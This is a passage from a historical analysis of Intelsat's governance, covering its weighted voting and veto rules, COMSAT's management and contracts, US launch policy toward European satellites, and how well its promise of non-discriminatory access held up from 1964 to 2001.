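| The United States and twelve smaller governors | 13 | 67 | Passes |

To block a decision, a group needed more than a third of the votes and at least four governors. The United States had more than a third of the votes itself, so it needed only three other governors, however small their voting shares. The minimum of four did not depend on the size of the Board. On a Board of 27, for instance, 24 governors could overrule the other three, but four opponents were enough to prevent this.

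The cap mattered more for what the United States could get passed. The four largest governors in the example had 64 votes under the cap and needed two more governors to pass a decision. Without the cap, they would have had 72 votes, enough to pass anything over the objections of the other sixteen.

Smaller members also found it hard to block a decision. The governors with the second, third and fourth most votes had 24 votes between them, so to block something the United States supported, they needed five smaller governors to join them and bring the total above one-third. The United States needed three partners to block a decision.

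The treaty also prevented the United States from blocking business by walking out of a meeting. A quorum required either a majority of governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three. Governors decided procedural questions by a simple majority of those present, with one vote each. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural. Two-thirds of the governors present could overrule that decision, again with one vote each, so a large investor's shares gave it no extra say in which voting rule applied.

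### Seats for small investors

Every year the members set a minimum share for a seat, aiming for a Board of about twenty. For the first Board, the treaty set the minimum at the share of the thirteenth-largest investor. As on the Interim Committee, smaller investors could combine their shares to reach the minimum.

The third way onto the Board, which was new, let five or more Signatories from the same region send a governor together, whatever their shares. The treaty used the regions defined by the International Telecommunication Union and allowed up to two such governors per region and five in all. If too many groups applied, those with the larger combined shares had priority.

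Five countries with the minimum share of 0.05 per cent each could therefore have a governor while owning only 0.25 per cent of Intelsat. In the example above, the extra half-point from the American excess would have tripled that governor's votes, to 0.75. On the all-but-three route, the governor still counted for as much as the American one. Three such governors could provide the partners the United States needed to block a decision, or refuse to join it.

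These regional governors could not block the wealthier members by themselves. Even if all five voted against a proposal, governors with two-thirds of the votes could still pass it. The regional seats gave poorer countries a voice in discussions and some value as allies.

Countries still commonly shared board seats when Intelsat was privatized in 2001. Shortly before then, an Intelsat announcement carried by SpaceNews put the number of governors at 27. One seat represented Britain and Ireland, and another represented Brazil, Portugal and Uruguay.

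### The American share over time

The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes in 1964, and the interim rules allowed this to fall to 50.6 per cent as new members joined. From 1973 its share followed its use of the satellites, and its vote was capped at 40 per cent. Snow puts US use in the mid-1980s at less than a quarter of the total, which implies that the cap had stopped mattering by then because the US vote would have been well below it.

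By then the two-thirds rule no longer gave the United States a veto either. With 25 per cent of the votes, it needed partners together holding more than 8.3 per cent to block a decision, as well as the three governors it had always needed. To pass a decision on votes, it needed partners with nearly 42 per cent. The all-but-three rule therefore mattered most in the first years after 1973, when the American share was still above one-third. The United States later lost influence because other countries' traffic grew, and it would have lost influence under the American plan too.

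### The Assembly and the Meeting of Signatories

By the 1969 conference on the permanent arrangements, Intelsat had 67 members. The Swiss delegate pointed out that about half the countries in the International Telecommunication Union had still been unable to join, according to the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Switzerland wanted a structure that would attract them. Canada wanted each body in the organization to take fair account of all members' aspirations, and called for an assembly of governments, a smaller governing body and a management body.

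Besides the Board, the 1971 treaty created two bodies in which every member took part. The Assembly of Parties normally met every two years and the Meeting of Signatories every year. Each member of either body had one vote, and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting. Forethought's table of the governing bodies describes voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but Article VIII of the treaty gives each Signatory one vote.

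The permanent treaty gave developing countries the equal vote that American officials had wanted to avoid in 1964, but only in bodies with a limited role.

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Every member government | One each | Views on general policy, treaty amendments, expulsion of states, findings on rival systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | Every investor | One each | General rules on access and charges, the limit on capital, the minimum share for a Board seat |
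| Board of Governors | Large investors and groups | By share, capped at 40% | Satellites, contracts, budgets, actual charges |

The treaty called the Assembly the "principal organ" of Intelsat, but on general policy the Assembly could only express views and make recommendations. The treaty also forbade each body to interfere with the powers of the others, so the Assembly could not order the Board to build a satellite or cancel a contract. The Board had to consider the Assembly's recommendations and report on what it had done about them, but it could reject them.

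The Meeting of Signatories had more control over money. It set the general rules for charges, but only on the Board's recommendation, and the Board then set the rates. When the Meeting voted on large increases in the limit on members' capital, each Signatory had one vote regardless of how much it had invested, so a third of the Signatories plus one could block an increase that the owners of most of the system wanted.

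Small states had their greatest power over amendments to the treaty. An amendment first needed approval from two-thirds of the Assembly, and then governments had to ratify it. It took effect if ratified either by two-thirds of the member states, provided they held at least two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85 per cent of the member states, regardless of their shares. Once in force, it bound every member that stayed in Intelsat, including those that had voted against it.

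Intelsat had 143 member states shortly before privatization. If all of them attended the Assembly, an amendment needed 96 votes, and 48 states could defeat it. Forty-eight states with the minimum share would together have owned 2.4 per cent of Intelsat. The amendment then had to be ratified by either 96 states with two-thirds of the shares or any 122 states. If the United States held more than a third of the shares, it could block the first route alone but needed 21 other states to block the second.

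### How often members voted

The voting rules set out what would happen if members disagreed, but Forethought reports that the Interim Committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Even the recommendation to replace the Committee with an assembly, a governing body and a management body was unanimous, according to the Swiss delegate at the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference. The United States had proposed three similar bodies in 1967, however, and agreeing to have three bodies did not settle the harder question of how each would vote.

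A record of unanimous decisions is weak evidence that the weights did not matter. On an ordinary matter, every member knew that COMSAT had enough votes to win, so a small investor had little to gain by forcing a vote. On a listed matter, COMSAT knew how many more votes it needed and could change a proposal before putting it forward. Either way, the decision could be unanimous. The two treaties also encouraged unanimity by requiring the Committee and the Board to seek unanimous agreement before voting.

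While the US Congress was considering a bill that affected Intelsat's privatization, Intelsat's Board began to arrange an emergency meeting of all the member nations and an arbitration tribunal to determine whether the bill would violate the treaty. Intelsat's announcement, carried by SpaceNews, warned that the United States might be expelled if it did not remedy a violation. Under the treaty, the Assembly decided whether to expel a state, and the United States had one of its 143 votes.

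## American control of management, contracts and launches

COMSAT drafted most of what the Interim Committee voted on, so the United States influenced Intelsat's decisions before any vote. American firms also won most of the contracts. The United States had the only Western rockets that could carry a communications satellite to geostationary orbit, so its partners needed its help to launch their own.

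### COMSAT as owner, voter and manager

The 1964 treaty required COMSAT to run the system within the Interim Committee's general policies. Under the Special Agreement (UK Foreign Office text), COMSAT drew up the programme and budget each year, recommended which type of satellite to build, evaluated bids, signed the contracts and operated the satellites. It then voted on its own proposals as the American Signatory. The same people sometimes filled several of these roles. In a symposium record, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) listed John Johnson, COMSAT's vice president for international affairs, as chairman of the Interim Committee. COMSAT News (1969) listed him alongside State Department and White House officials.

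Other members had a few ways to check the manager's work. COMSAT had to give their representatives the information they needed. The Committee could also choose technicians from member countries to help assess designs, but COMSAT could reject any of its choices.

Members shared COMSAT's costs as manager in proportion to their quotas, which gave COMSAT a conflict of interest over research. At the original quotas, if COMSAT spent $1 million of Intelsat's money in its own laboratories, the other members paid $390,000 of it, while COMSAT's engineers gained the experience. In 1968 outside contractors received only 13 per cent of the research spending. Other members objected, and by 1972 the contractors' share had risen to 50 per cent.

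COMSAT also took voting instructions from the US government. In November 1968 officials were deciding how it should vote on a European proposal to allow regional satellite systems outside Intelsat. John Johnson of COMSAT recommended voting in favour. O'Malley and O'Connell (1968) opposed the idea in *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*. O'Connell was the president's telecommunications adviser and O'Malley worked for him. COMSAT was more willing to compromise than the government here, but it still managed Intelsat for all the members while taking orders from one of them.

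The main argument for the arrangement was speed. Richard Colino, a former COMSAT executive who headed Intelsat in the mid-1980s, argued that COMSAT's privileged role made the system faster and more efficient to build, and that its resources helped attract developing countries. Early Bird was launched less than eight months after the treaty opened for signature, although COMSAT had ordered it before Intelsat existed. The treaty aimed for global coverage in late 1967, but COMSAT didn't achieve it until 1969. COMSAT had a financial reason to manage well, because under the original quotas it paid 61% of the cost of any waste.

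### Who won the contracts

The treaty required COMSAT and the Committee to buy the best equipment at the best price. They had to try to spread the work among member countries, roughly in proportion to their quotas, only if bids were comparable in quality, delivery time and price (including freight and insurance). A British firm that asked 10 per cent more than an American one for the same equipment would have had no claim to the work, even though Britain was paying 8.4 per cent of the bill. Even when bids were comparable, a split by quota would have given American firms about 61 per cent of the work.

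COMSAT had to consult the Committee before inviting bids for any contract likely to exceed $500,000, and it needed the Committee's approval to sign one above that amount. It could usually choose contractors for smaller jobs itself. These rules did not apply to contracts COMSAT had signed before the treaty, such as its order for Early Bird.

Members also shared the technology they paid for, within limits. Contractors had to disclose inventions that came directly from Intelsat work, and firms in any member country could use them without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own satellites and control system. A French company could therefore use an American invention from an Intelsat contract in an Intelsat satellite, but this gave it no right to use the invention in a French one. This rule excluded rockets and launching. If a contractor's older inventions were part of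 the work, other firms that needed them could use them on "fair and reasonable terms".

The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) gives the share of contracts that went to firms outside the United States, most of them in Western Europe.

| Satellites | First launch | Non-American share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat I (Early Bird) | April 1965 | None |
| Intelsat II | October 1966 | 3% |
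| Intelsat III | September 1968 | 6% |
| Intelsat IV | Due December 1970 or early 1971 | 28% to 37%, depending on incentive payments |

By the early 1970s, the United States had provided 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat had spent 92 per cent of its money there. Foreign firms received a larger share of the spending on Intelsat IV, though still less than the 48 per cent of the capital that the other members provided. This larger share is compatible with the 92 per cent figure if that figure also covers the earlier satellites and the rockets, which were all American.

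European governments already worried about a "technology gap" with the United States. In June 1967 France and West Germany merged two national projects into one, called Symphonie, to build and launch two communications satellites. The CIA thought they wanted to strengthen Europe's aerospace industry and help their firms win more Intelsat contracts, and it took the jump in the foreign share of Intelsat IV as evidence that the plan was working. This is doubtful, because work on most of Symphonie's systems began only in early 1970, about a year before the first Intelsat IV was launched. Pressure from other members more likely explains the jump.

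Symphonie's history gives some support to Intelsat's best-price rule. France and West Germany agreed to divide the contracts equally between their firms, and the CIA reported that they had to reshuffle the work several times to keep the balance. The cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, and the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. Technical problems were also to blame. The planned European rocket, Europa II, could carry no more than about 400 pounds, so the designers had to remove an antenna. Each Symphonie satellite could carry two television channels, compared with twelve for an Intelsat IV.

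### Rockets and rival satellites

In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved a policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. The White House sent it to the departments concerned, with a copy to COMSAT, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965). The policy barred American officials from giving help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems. A country that wanted American satellite or rocket technology had to promise in writing to use it in keeping with Intelsat's rules.

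The United States also had a military reason for caution. A rocket that launches satellites can, with some changes, carry a nuclear warhead, and France was building its own nuclear force against American wishes. A separate directive of April 1964 already restricted American help with French missiles. European complaints about rockets therefore concerned two American policies, one meant to protect Intelsat and the other to avoid helping France build nuclear missiles.

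Some American officials soon thought the restrictions might backfire. In May 1966 Arnold Frutkin, NASA's head of international affairs, warned that the Europeans might redirect their entire space effort into competing with the United States. That summer the United States offered to sell rockets and launches to Europe's rocket organization and to help it with design, provided that any use for communications satellites respected the Intelsat agreements.

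Rostow (1967) circulated a slightly softer policy in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. The United States "may decline" to share technology that was critical to developing communications satellites if officials had determined that the other country would use it in a way inconsistent with a single global system. Officials did not have to accept that country's account of its intentions. The policy covered satellites, rockets, components, detailed drawings, manufacturing methods and launches, even of experimental satellites. It exempted ground stations, general scientific information and the inventions that Intelsat's contractors had to disclose.

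The most powerful of these controls was over launches. O'Connell wrote in 1968 that no country could set up a regional system without American launches, and called them "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments to INTELSAT". He opposed promising even Canada a launch for a domestic satellite unless the terms protected Intelsat, because he expected France to immediately demand the same for the Symphonie satellite.

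In October 1968, NASA answered the request to launch Symphonie. It would launch both satellites for a fee if the two sides could agree on the project's experimental character, and any later use of the system would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. The first French reactions were fairly mild. In a telegram attached to O'Connell's memo, the US embassy in Paris reported that Robert Aubinière, head of the French space agency, personally thought the reply was good. A Foreign Ministry official was pleased that NASA had agreed but regretted its narrow definition of "experimental", which seemed to rule out regular government traffic. But Symphonie's directors concluded that the United States would not launch European communications satellites for regular service, and they decided to use a European rocket, although it would cost more and was less certain to work.

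The Americans had reasons to doubt that Symphonie was only an experiment. According to the CIA, French officials soon said unofficially that they saw it as the first stage of an operational system. They later dropped that idea, but in 1969 France asked how the United States would react if Symphonie carried telephone traffic between African countries. The US embassy doubted that even France had decided what the satellites were for.

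The terms for later European satellites were even less certain. In an October 1970 letter, the State Department told European governments that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans took this to mean that only a two-thirds vote against their satellite could stop it. In February 1971, after pressure from COMSAT and the American aerospace industry, the State Department wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, each with one vote in the planned assembly. If all of them voted, the Europeans would need 26 votes under their reading of the first letter and 52 under the second.

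The two sides then disagreed about what counted as Europe. The European plan included television for a broadcasting region that stretched from Iceland to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. In September 1971 the United States said that it would support no more than television in the wider region, and in June 1972 it refused to accept that region as the basis for a European system. The governments in the European Space Research Organisation had meanwhile agreed to use European rockets if they cost at most 25 per cent more than foreign ones. If the United States refused a launch, the governments would pay the full cost of a European one, including development.

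The Europa II rocket failed in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. That July they met in Brussels and agreed to build a new one, Ariane. Venditti (2019) describes the conference as a first concrete step towards independent European access to space, after industrial, financial and political disputes had held up earlier attempts.

André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, believed that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the Symphonie launches without special conditions, but that probably overstates the American role. Only France and Belgium had consistently supported a European rocket. Britain preferred to buy American launches, and West Germany had lost enthusiasm after Europa II failed. The Brussels deal also gave West Germany a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle and Britain a maritime communications satellite.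 American launch policy gave the French a strong argument, but they still had to bargain for the other governments' support.

The final terms for Symphonie came too late to affect the decision. After Europa II was cancelled, France and West Germany turned back to NASA, and the three governments signed an agreement, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974), eleven months after the Brussels conference. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, not commercial ones. The Europeans turned to Ariane because the United States might refuse to launch the commercial satellites they wanted to build next, although it never refused to launch Symphonie.

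### The renegotiation of 1969 to 1971

Under Article IX of the 1964 treaty, the Interim Committee was to consider whether to keep the interim arrangements or create a permanent organization, with its own international administrative and technical staff as an alternative to COMSAT. When the INTELSAT Conference opened in Washington in 1969, the United States wanted COMSAT to remain the manager, while European governments wanted an international executive to take over.

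France had a more radical plan, according to O'Malley. It wanted Intelsat only to coordinate three regional systems: one for the Americas, one for Europe and Africa, and one for Asia. He thought France hoped to dominate the European and African system and would probably leave the Asian one to the Soviet Union. He objected that many developing countries in South America and Africa would have no real choice of system, and he suggested that the State Department ask for their views before the conference.

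Smaller members wanted more say in the organization, and O'Connell was willing to give them a forum but not much power. He compared the proposed assembly to a shareholders' meeting, where members without a seat on the governing body could develop "some sense of participation". He wanted to keep out government representatives who were not investors in Intelsat. He warned that if governments took part and votes did not depend on use, the assembly might become too powerful and harm the largest users, particularly the United States.

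The American delegation also considered what to do about members that refused to sign. In *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, English (1969) circulated a draft arguing that the new arrangements could begin without every existing member, provided those left out received a fair financial settlement. If so, a single small country could not hold up the treaty.

Japan and Australia, which had served as the United States' counterweight to Europe in 1964, proposed the compromise that COMSAT would stay on as manager for a fixed period and then hand over to an international executive.

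The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* gave COMSAT a six-year management contract from February 1973. At first a Secretary General handled the accounts, prepared the budgets, recommended the charges and calculated the investment shares. COMSAT kept the technical work, including evaluating bids, negotiating satellite contracts, arranging launches and running the control centre. The Secretary General or a representative could observe major contract negotiations but could not take part. COMSAT answered directly to the Board of Governors, and the Secretary General had no authority over it.

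A Director General, whom the Board appointed and the Assembly of Parties confirmed, had to replace the Secretary General by the end of 1976. COMSAT then worked under the Director General's supervision until its contract ended in February 1979. The treaty left the structure of the permanent staff to be decided later. The Board had to obtain reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world and recommend a structure within four years, and the Assembly then had a year to adopt one. The Director General also had to contract out as much technical and operational work as practicable, with due regard to cost, so COMSAT could still hope for some business after it stopped being the manager.

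The treaty also changed the rule for comparable bids, requiring Intelsat to choose the one that would best stimulate worldwide competition. European countries lost their claim to a share of the work in proportion to their investment. But when their firms matched an American bid, they could now argue that an industry dominated by American firms needed competitors from elsewhere.

COMSAT did well to keep managing Intelsat for another six years, which brought its total since 1964 to fourteen and a half years. The United States also kept the headquarters in Washington. The Europeans won more of the lasting changes. COMSAT had to give up management by a set date, the United States lost its veto, and the Europeans could build regional systems if these did not cause Intelsat significant economic harm. Developing countries gained an equal vote in an assembly of governments, which O'Connell had advised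 against.

The United States had also wanted Intelsat's findings on separate satellite systems to bind its members, but the treaty made them only recommendations. American control of launches partly made up for this. On 1 September 1971, twelve days after the treaty opened for signature, the State Department told the Europeans that it would treat Intelsat's vote as binding when deciding whether to launch their satellites. As long as the Europeans depended on American rockets, they could lose a launch over a recommendation that the treaty let them ignore. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in December 1979, ten months after COMSAT's management contract ended.

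## What the guarantee of non-discriminatory access promised

Most of Intelsat's members had no plans to launch satellites, so they cared less about who controlled the rockets than about whether they could rely on the satellites Intelsat already had in orbit. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), promised them access in several clauses, which together covered less than the phrase "non-discriminatory access" suggests. Any country could apply for satellite capacity at the common price, but no other country had to accept its calls.

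### The promise, clause by clause

Under Article III, Intelsat's "prime objective" was to supply the satellites for international public telecommunications, "available on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world". It was to do this on a commercial basis, so users had to pay. Intelsat did not supply earth stations, and a country without one could not use its right of access. Public telecommunications meant telephone, telegraph, telex, fax and data traffic, the relay of radio and television programmes between earth stations, and circuits leased for any of these. Intelsat had a weaker duty to carry some other kinds of traffic.

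| Service | Intelsat's duty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| International public services | Prime objective | Commercial terms |
| Domestic public services across the high seas or foreign territory | Same as international | Commercial terms |
| Domestic public services across exceptional natural barriers, where no high-capacity land link exists | Same as international | Advance approval by the Meeting of Signatories |
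| Other domestic public services | Must offer without discrimination | Only if the prime objective does not suffer |
| Specialized services, such as navigation, weather and direct broadcasting | May offer on request | No military purposes, no harm to public services, authorization by the Assembly |

A call from California to Hawaii therefore had the same standing as one to Japan, and a call to New York ranked below both if capacity ran short.

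Article V required Intelsat to charge "all applicants", including countries outside Intelsat, the same rate for the same type of use. But the Board of Governors defined the types of use, so it could set different prices for different types, as it did with its cheap domestic leases. The rule also applied only to Intelsat's own charge, not to the prices at which national operators resold the capacity.

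Article VIII gave the Meeting of Signatories the power to set general rules for approving earth stations, allotting capacity and fixing charges. The Board recommended these rules and then applied them. Each Signatory had one vote in the Meeting, so the largest investors could not adopt a discriminatory rule by themselves. Small investors could adopt only rules that the Board had recommended.

Under Article VII, the Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote, reviewed the general rules "to ensure the application of the principle of non-discrimination". The treaty did not specify what would happen if the Assembly found a rule discriminatory. A government could argue that "ensure" implied a power to overturn the rule, but the Board could reply that the other bodies only had to consider the Assembly's views. The review also did not cover individual decisions, such as the rejection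 of one country's earth station. A government could complain to the Assembly about such a decision, but the treaty gave the Assembly only the power to "consider" complaints.

Article X covered countries outside Intelsat. The Board set the terms on which their operators could use the satellites, but it had to follow the general rules and charge the common rate.

### How a small country got connected

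In 1976, a small island state that wanted twenty telephone channels could join Intelsat if it belonged to the International Telecommunication Union. It had to accept the treaty without reservations and deposit a document with the US government, which kept the treaty's records. Either the state's government or an operator it named also had to sign the Operating Agreement. Existing members could not vote on the application or veto it. Membership began on the day the United States received the document.

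The country had not yet used the satellites, so it took the minimum investment share of 0.05 per cent, or about $177,000 based on Intelsat's 1975 capital. It then built an earth station at its own expense, and its Signatory applied for approval. The Secretary General could approve a station of a standard type. For any other type, COMSAT evaluated the application and the Board decided.

Intelsat had a technical reason to require approval for stations, because a badly adjusted one can interfere with other users of the same satellite. But an expensive standard could keep a poor country out as effectively as a refusal, and COMSAT recommended the standards. The Board could approve non-standard stations, so a country that couldn't afford to meet the standard might still get access. The Board could also act on an application without waiting for someone to write the general rules.

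Next, the Signatory applied for twenty channels. The Secretary General held regional meetings to forecast traffic, so ideally Intelsat would have planned for this demand. The Board set the terms, and COMSAT allotted the capacity. The treaty put international calls ahead of most domestic ones, but it had no rule for dividing a full satellite among countries that all wanted it for international calls. The guarantee gave the island state equal treatment but no fixed amount of capacity.

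The island state paid $165,600 a year at the common price, which was $8,280 a channel in 1976. This was about 0.14 per cent of Intelsat's 1975 revenue, so the state's investment share would eventually rise to roughly that level. It would then have to invest about $320,000 more.

The country could also have used the satellites without joining. Its telecommunications operator would have applied for approval of the earth station and for capacity, and would have paid the same rate. It would not have had to buy a share or contribute to future satellites, but it would have had no vote and received none of the money that Intelsat returned to its owners. It could have sent any complaint through the Board to the Meeting of Signatories, which could only express a view.

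Many places used Intelsat without a membership of their own. COMSAT counted about 120 countries and territories that used the system full-time in the late 1970s, when Intelsat had just over 100 members. Some of these users were territories of member states, so the difference between the two figures is not the number of non-member countries using the system. Hong Kong, for example, was covered by Britain's membership. Britain's Signatory formally submitted Hong Kong's applications, but the company Cable & Wireless handled most of the territory's dealings with Intelsat and paid the charges itself.

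### How a member could lose its rights

A member could lose some or all of its rights in the following ways:

- A government could withdraw by notifying the United States. It lost its votes at once, and its membership normally ended three months later. If only its Signatory withdrew, the government had to take over the role, name a replacement or leave Intelsat.
- If a Signatory was three months late with a capital contribution, its rights were automatically suspended. After another three months, the Board could recommend expulsion, and the Meeting of Signatories decided.
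- If a Signatory broke another obligation, the Board could notify it and give it three months to correct the problem. The Board could then suspend its rights and recommend expulsion to the Meeting.
- If a government broke the treaty, the Assembly could expel it with immediate effect. The Assembly had to consider the government's defence, but it did not have to give it time to correct the breach.
- If a user was three months late in paying utilization charges, the Board had to impose "appropriate sanctions", which the treaty did not define.
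- A government that applied the treaty provisionally while it sought approval at home lost its membership if it did not ratify within two years.

Either the Assembly or the Meeting could expel a member by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. A suspended Signatory kept all its obligations, so it could owe money for new satellites without having a say in them.

A country expelled from Intelsat lost its votes and its share of ownership, but not necessarily its telephone service. Intelsat still had the objective of serving all areas of the world, and countries outside the organization could use its satellites. To isolate a country completely, members had to expel it and then refuse it as a customer, and the treaty clearly authorized only the expulsion.

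Members that wanted to cut off a country might also have been helped by a clause that let the Assembly decide on measures to keep Intelsat's activities from conflicting with any general multilateral convention that at least two-thirds of the members had joined. The UN Charter appears to qualify, and it allows the Security Council to call for an interruption of communications as a sanction. If the Council had done so, the members would have had a much better legal case for cutting off the country than if they had acted on their own.

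### What arbitration could repair

A member that thought Intelsat had violated its rights could take the organization to binding arbitration if the two did not settle within a reasonable time. The member named one arbitrator, and Intelsat had sixty days to name another. These two then had thirty days to choose a president from a panel of eleven legal experts selected by the Assembly. If they could not agree, the panel's chairman had ten days to choose one. A member could therefore wait about a hundred days for a tribunal to be formed. The tribunal could then recommend provisional measures to protect the member's rights until it ruled.

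The tribunal could declare a decision by one of Intelsat's bodies void, and its ruling bound every member. A country with 0.05 per cent of the shares could in principle have a decision overturned even if the whole Board had supported it. If Intelsat refused to take part, the tribunal could still rule for the country, provided it found the case well-founded.

But the country could not recover losses caused by a lack of service. Under Article 18 of the Operating Agreement, Signatories could not claim against Intelsat or each other for the "unavailability, delay or faultiness" of telecommunications services. If the Board wrongly denied a country capacity for a year, the tribunal could annul the decision, but the country's Signatory could not claim the income it had lost.

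The tribunal also heard only legal disputes, so a member could not use it to challenge a policy that was lawful but unwise. Countries that had never joined Intelsat had no right to use the tribunal. If a dispute arose after a government had left, the tribunal could hear it only if that government agreed. If a Signatory had left, both sides had to agree. Cases already under way continued after a member left.

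Arbitration could not create a link between two countries if one of them did not want it. The treaty allowed national operators to negotiate agreements to exchange traffic, subject to their own countries' laws, but it did not require them to agree. If an American law stopped AT&T from exchanging calls with another country, Intelsat could supply that country with capacity but could not connect it to the United States.

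### The limits on military use

The treaty's military exclusion applied only to specialized services, such as navigation, space research, weather observation and broadcasting directly to the public. Intelsat could not provide these "for military purposes", either on its ordinary satellites or on separate ones it supplied. The definition of public services, which included leased telephone and data circuits, had no such exclusion, so the treaty's restriction did not stop an army from leasing an ordinary telephone circuit through its national operator.

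The treaty also allowed members to build separate satellites used solely for national security without consulting Intelsat.

### Who could physically cut a link

A country's legal right to capacity gave it no control over most of the equipment that carried its calls.

| Equipment | Who operated it | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own earth station | Usually its national operator | Stops all its traffic through that station |
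| An earth station in another country | That country's operator, under its own law | Stops traffic between the two through that station |
| The satellite | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own management | Stops traffic for every country using the part switched off |

Each satellite relayed signals through several transponders, which received them in one frequency band, amplified them and sent them back down in another. The control centre could switch off a transponder, but several countries often shared one. A more practical way to exclude a single country was for Intelsat to withdraw that country's assigned frequencies and ask other countries' stations to stop exchanging signals with it, which required their cooperation.

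The United States was nevertheless in a strong position. Intelsat's headquarters were in Washington, and COMSAT ran the control centre until 1979. Control signals went through ground stations in Italy, Australia and the United States, which Intelsat leased from their national owners. An American government willing to break the treaty could have disrupted the system, but it would also have disrupted much of its own overseas traffic.

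### How the promise held up

There is no clear case of Intelsat refusing a country or cutting it off for political reasons between 1964 and 2001, but the evidence is incomplete. Membership records show which countries belonged, but not whether their calls went through. American regulatory files on Cuba cover only the American half of each link. Neither source would include a country that never applied because it expected a refusal.

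#### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union gained access to Intelsat through an agreement with the United States long before it became a member. In 1971 the two countries agreed to add two satellite circuits to the hotline between their leaders. Under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, one circuit would use Intelsat and the other the Soviet Molniya II system. The Soviet Union would build and operate its own earth station for the Intelsat circuit. The United States would arrange the station's access with Intelsat and pay for transmission through the satellite.

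This was an easy test of the promise, because both superpowers wanted the link and the United States made the arrangements. The Soviet Union later dealt with Intelsat directly. In August 1985, its communications ministry signed a memorandum to "regularize in a more formal way" its use of the satellites, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelsat to Sell and Lease Space on Its System*. The memorandum described the rights that outside users already had under the treaty, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation*, part of a 1989 report printed for a US Senate committee. The Soviet Union sent observers to Intelsat's meetings as a "non-owner user".

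The Senate report named only the Soviet Union, East Germany and North Korea as members of the International Telecommunication Union that had not joined Intelsat. The list was incomplete, since Poland, Hungary, Cuba and several other countries also joined later. The Soviet Union joined in 1991.

#### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba did not join Intelsat until October 2000, but it had used the system for years despite the American trade embargo. In one application described by the FCC (1987), AT&T asked to lease half of a satellite circuit from COMSAT for an aviation line to Cuba. The signal would go up from an earth station in Pennsylvania, and the Cuban operator would supply the matching half from Havana.

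The US embargo on Cuba affected the American half of the circuit, between the United States and the satellite. The State Department told the FCC in 1987 that satellite circuits to Cuba over existing Intelsat facilities did not conflict with American policy, according to the FCC (1989). But business arrangements with Cuban operators still needed a licence from the US Treasury. COMSAT also had to ask the FCC for temporary permission each time it provided certain services to Cuba. When it applied for standing permission, it told the FCC (1992) that none of its requests had ever been denied. It also argued that it did not "go into" Cuba, because it supplied only the link between the United States and the satellite.

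That record covers only COMSAT's own requests, not everything American companies or Cubans might have wanted. Still, it suggests that the political restrictions came from the US government, not from Intelsat. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (1996) allowed AT&T to lease 24 digital circuits to connect with an earth station in Cuba, four years before Cuba joined Intelsat.

North Korea appears to have had similar access. FAS describes a ground station near Pyongyang that used Intelsat's Indian Ocean satellite and a satellite communications centre installed in 1986 with French technical support. It is unclear when the Intelsat service began, but the description covers the years up to about 1990. North Korea joined Intelsat in May 2001, two months before privatization.

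#### Taiwan

Taiwan's case was harder because another government claimed to represent it. The Republic of China, which governed Taiwan, ratified the treaty in 1972. It gave notice of withdrawal in September 1976 and left that December, according to a footnote in the UN's text of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977 and declared the earlier signatures illegal and void.

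Formally, Taiwan left Intelsat voluntarily. But the treaty allowed an outside operator to apply for capacity only if its territory was not under a member's jurisdiction. If Taiwan counted as part of China, China's Signatory would have had to apply on its behalf. It is unclear how Intelsat handled this or what happened to Taiwan's service immediately after it left.

#### Enemies inside Intelsat

Algeria, Kuwait and Lebanon declared that joining Intelsat did not mean they recognized Israel, another member. South Africa was a member throughout the later decades of apartheid. The treaty protected isolated governments by providing that a change in a country's status in the International Telecommunication Union would not directly force it out of Intelsat.

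Several members also fought wars against each other. Israel fought Egypt and Syria in October 1973, less than eight months after the permanent treaty took effect. Iran and Iraq were at war from 1980 to 1988, Britain and Argentina fought in 1982, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Dutch government's list of parties to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* still includes all these countries. The first departure it records is Bulgaria's in 2012, but it omits Taiwan, so it may also omit other former members.

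A country could remain a member of Intelsat and still lose telephone service. The treaty did not suspend a member's access for being at war, but enemies could stop exchanging calls with each other, and fighting could destroy an earth station. When Iraq occupied Kuwait, the Kuwaiti government lost control of its territory and any earth station there. Intelsat could not restore that ground equipment, even though it could keep satellite capacity available for Kuwait.

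#### The American threat against Iran

The most direct known challenge to the promise came from the United States in April 1980, when Iran had held American hostages for five months and US officials were considering further sanctions. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that officials discussed interrupting satellite communications with Iran and planned to ask COMSAT about the technical implications.

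COMSAT no longer managed Intelsat by then, so it could stop its own service to Iran but not other countries' service. The officials decided not to interrupt the link immediately, because it was useful for intelligence and kept them in contact with intermediaries in Tehran and with Bruce Laingen, the senior American diplomat held there.

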